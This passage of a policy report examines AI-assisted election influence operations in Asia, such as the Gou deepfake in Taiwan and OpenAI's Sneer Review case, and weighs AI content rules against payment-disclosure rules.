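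Marta Temido, who led the EU mission, said buying followers was "not illegal" but could mislead voters. The mission did not show who had paid for the followers. An opponent could in principle buy followers for a candidate to embarrass them, so a penalty would need evidence of who paid, such as an invoice.

### China-linked operations

On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a recording appeared on YouTube in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, seemed to endorse one of the candidates. Gou had left the race in November and had made no such statement. Microsoft's security analysts suspected the recording was AI-made and attributed it to a China-linked group they call Storm-1376. The group had also spread AI-made memes accusing Lai Ching-te, the eventual winner, of embezzlement. YouTube removed the recording before many people heard it.

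Taiwan's removal procedure had closed the night before, and Gou was no longer a candidate anyway. A court could in theory punish the makers, but only if Taiwanese police could arrest them.

In early 2025, Meta removed a network that originated in China and targeted Taiwan, Japan and Myanmar. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) says the company did so before the network could build a real audience.

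OpenAI found a similar weakness in an operation of probable Chinese origin that it called Sneer Review. The operators wrote dozens of Chinese-language comments criticising a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party, then published an article claiming that the game had met with widespread criticism, with their own comments as the evidence. They also generated 220 comments for a TikTok video attacking a Pakistani activist. The video displayed only 199 comments, so most of them were probably the operators' own.

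The operators apparently worked in an office-like setting, since they also used ChatGPT to draft a performance review describing how they had set up the accounts. One user wrote that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3, in which real people engage on several platforms, but this rating applied only if the likes and views were authentic.

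A pro-China network was also active during the Philippine midterm campaign. Balbedina (2025) reported for the news site PressOne.PH that by 16 April 2025 it had 223 accounts on X and 3,458 posts. The accounts shared snippets of a fake video of Marcos using illegal drugs, along with Chinese-language blog posts and news stories about Sara Duterte. Comelec could ask X to remove the video, but X had not signed Comelec's pledge of cooperation.

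### What the rules cover

The table covers only the provisions on AI campaign content and the bans in the same Philippine resolution. It excludes older laws on libel or false statements.

| | Philippines | India | South Korea | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written text comments | Only from candidates and parties, with no format for text | No | No | No | No |
| Unregistered private accounts | Only when they spread falsehoods | No | Yes | Yes, for public posts | Yes |
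| Foreign operators | On paper | No | On paper | Yes, by blocking posts | Yes, by removing recordings |
| Human-written lies | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Undisclosed payment | No | No | No | No | Only in part, since platforms must keep payers' details |

The Philippine resolution looks the strongest because Comelec defined and banned much more than deepfakes. It defines astroturfing as making a message look as if it has broad grassroots support, which describes High Five almost exactly. Its definition of "false amplifiers" covers anything that artificially increases the reach of a political message, such as bought followers.

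But, as with deepfakes, the ban applies only to falsehoods. A comment such as "Great work, Mr President!" is an opinion, even when its supposed author does not exist. Neither Marcos nor Sara Duterte was a candidate in 2025, so officials would also have to show that the comments were meant to help or harm their allied candidates or parties.

The label duty would not have solved the problem either, because nobody has shown that a candidate or party commissioned High Five's comments.

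| Operation | Result under the local AI rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High Five | Probably not covered, apart from any false comments | OpenAI banned the accounts |
| Three TikTok networks | Banned if they spread falsehoods | TikTok removed them |
| Inflated follower counts | Not covered | EU observers reported them after the vote |
| Pro-China accounts on X | Covered only if the fake video targeted a party or coalition in the election | Journalists exposed them |
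| Rhee Park School's alleged comment team | Not covered, since the comments were text | Police acted under older laws |
| BJP surrogate groups in Mandi | No rule at the time | Researchers documented them |
| Gou recording | Probably outside the removal procedure | YouTube removed it |

In none of these cases is there any sign that an AI rule led to the removal or the investigation.

Human-written lies are easier to punish when the author is known. On 5 February 2026 a Korean court fined Lee Soo-jung, a criminal profiler who chaired a local branch of Kim Moon-soo's party, 3 million won (about €2,000). During the campaign Lee Soo-jung had posted a false claim on Facebook that Lee Jae-myung's two sons had been exempted from military service, according to Korean Law Demystified!'s *Posting False Election Claims on Social Media* (2026). The case was simple because Lee Soo-jung had posted openly,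 and it required no proof that anyone had used AI, but the fine still came eight months after the vote. Comment teams deliberately make their authors hard to find.

### Indirect effects on platforms and parties

Rules may affect paid networks even when they don't cover them. Platforms could find it easier to remove a political post when an official cites a local rule against it, and Meta accepted most of Comelec's requests during the campaign. An election body that watches closely may also push a company to search for networks before the vote.

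There is little evidence that this happened in the cases above. TikTok said it removed the accounts for inauthentic behaviour, and Meta also targets networks of fake accounts. Both companies can apply these policies in countries that have no AI law. TikTok now reports its removals of influence networks separately, so researchers could compare how many it removes before elections in countries with and without AI rules. They would need to allow for differences in population and in how many networks were operating.

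Rules could also make parties more careful. A Philippine candidate who has signed Comelec's pledge not to spread disinformation, and risks a complaint for breaking it, might refuse an agency's offer of fake comments.

The same threat gives a less scrupulous candidate a reason to buy the comments through a friend or a contractor. The promise covers only registered accounts, so fake support is safest on unregistered ones. Politicians in the 2018 study kept their distance from the work years before the AI rules. More distance reduces a party's legal risk but does not necessarily reduce the number of fake accounts voters see.

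Strategists may be easier to deter than politicians because they depend on corporate clients and respectable jobs in advertising, and many multinational agencies reportedly forbid contracts with politicians. A strategist might fear public exposure more than a small fine, so election bodies could publish the names of agencies once they have solid evidence and have given the agencies a chance to reply. Advertising associations could also expel members who sell fake accounts, even between elections.

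### Following the money and the accounts

A rule on undisclosed payment would cover much more of this work. It could require anyone who takes money for a political post to name the person who paid. The rule would apply whether a human or an AI wrote the post and whether or not it was true, so officials would not have to decide whether the content was false.

Paid operators would have the same reason to ignore this duty as forgers have to ignore AI labels. But a payment often leaves both payer and recipient with a bank record, an invoice or a message, while an unlabelled text comment contains no reliable sign that AI wrote it. Influencers also compete so fiercely that they steal one another's accounts, and some might report a rival.

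Such a rule could burden ordinary people if lawmakers drafted it badly. A student who gets a free T-shirt at a rally should not have to add a notice to every post about the candidate. Lawmakers could apply the rule only above a minimum payment and place the main duty on the agency, which keeps accounts and knows the client.

Spending reports could help in the same way, but the Philippine system is weak. Candidates and parties must declare their contributions and spending, including what third parties spent for them, within 30 days after the election, so voters get no figures before they vote. Comelec planned to publish the 2025 reports online for the first time.

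Candidates also have a reason to understate their spending. The limit is 3 pesos (about €0.05) per voter for parties and has not changed since 1991. Several candidates told the EU mission that the limit kept them from reporting truthfully. It does not cover spending before the official campaign, because the Supreme Court has ruled that a person becomes a candidate only when the campaign starts.

Even if the spending total were reported honestly, an auditor could learn little from it about a comment team. Three pesos for each of the 69.7 million registered voters comes to about 209 million pesos, or €3.3 million. The Indonesian team's monthly wages would be about 0.15 percent of that, which would hardly change the total, so an auditor would have to look at who received the money.

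Suppose a party pays an agency 2 million pesos for "social media management", and the agency pays ten influencers 100,000 pesos each. The party's report might show one payment to a legitimate business. If the agency also had to list its subcontractors, officials would have ten names to compare with the posts. An agency that lied would be falsifying a financial record, which is easier to prove than an intention to deceive voters.

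Records of paid advertisements allow observers to track campaign spending. Using public data, the EU mission estimated that the main Senate candidates spent 149 million pesos on Facebook advertising. It also counted 54 advertisements, worth over 9 million pesos, that were still running during the silence period before polling day. The mission published no similar estimate for influencers or comment accounts, whose payments do not pass through Facebook's advertising system.

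Platforms could publish a page's daily follower growth and remove fake followers during a campaign. This would require no ruling on anyone's speech, and it would also protect a candidate whose opponent had bought the fake followers. An election body could require party workers who administer a chat group to state their party role in its description. A voter in Mandi's cleanliness group would then know that a BJP member helps run it, whoever wrote the messages.

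Payment rules are much less useful against foreign operators, since an election body can't inspect a bank account in another country. Voters depend mainly on platforms to find these operators' accounts. The companies that ran Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT all found networks in 2025, but each saw only the activity on its own service.
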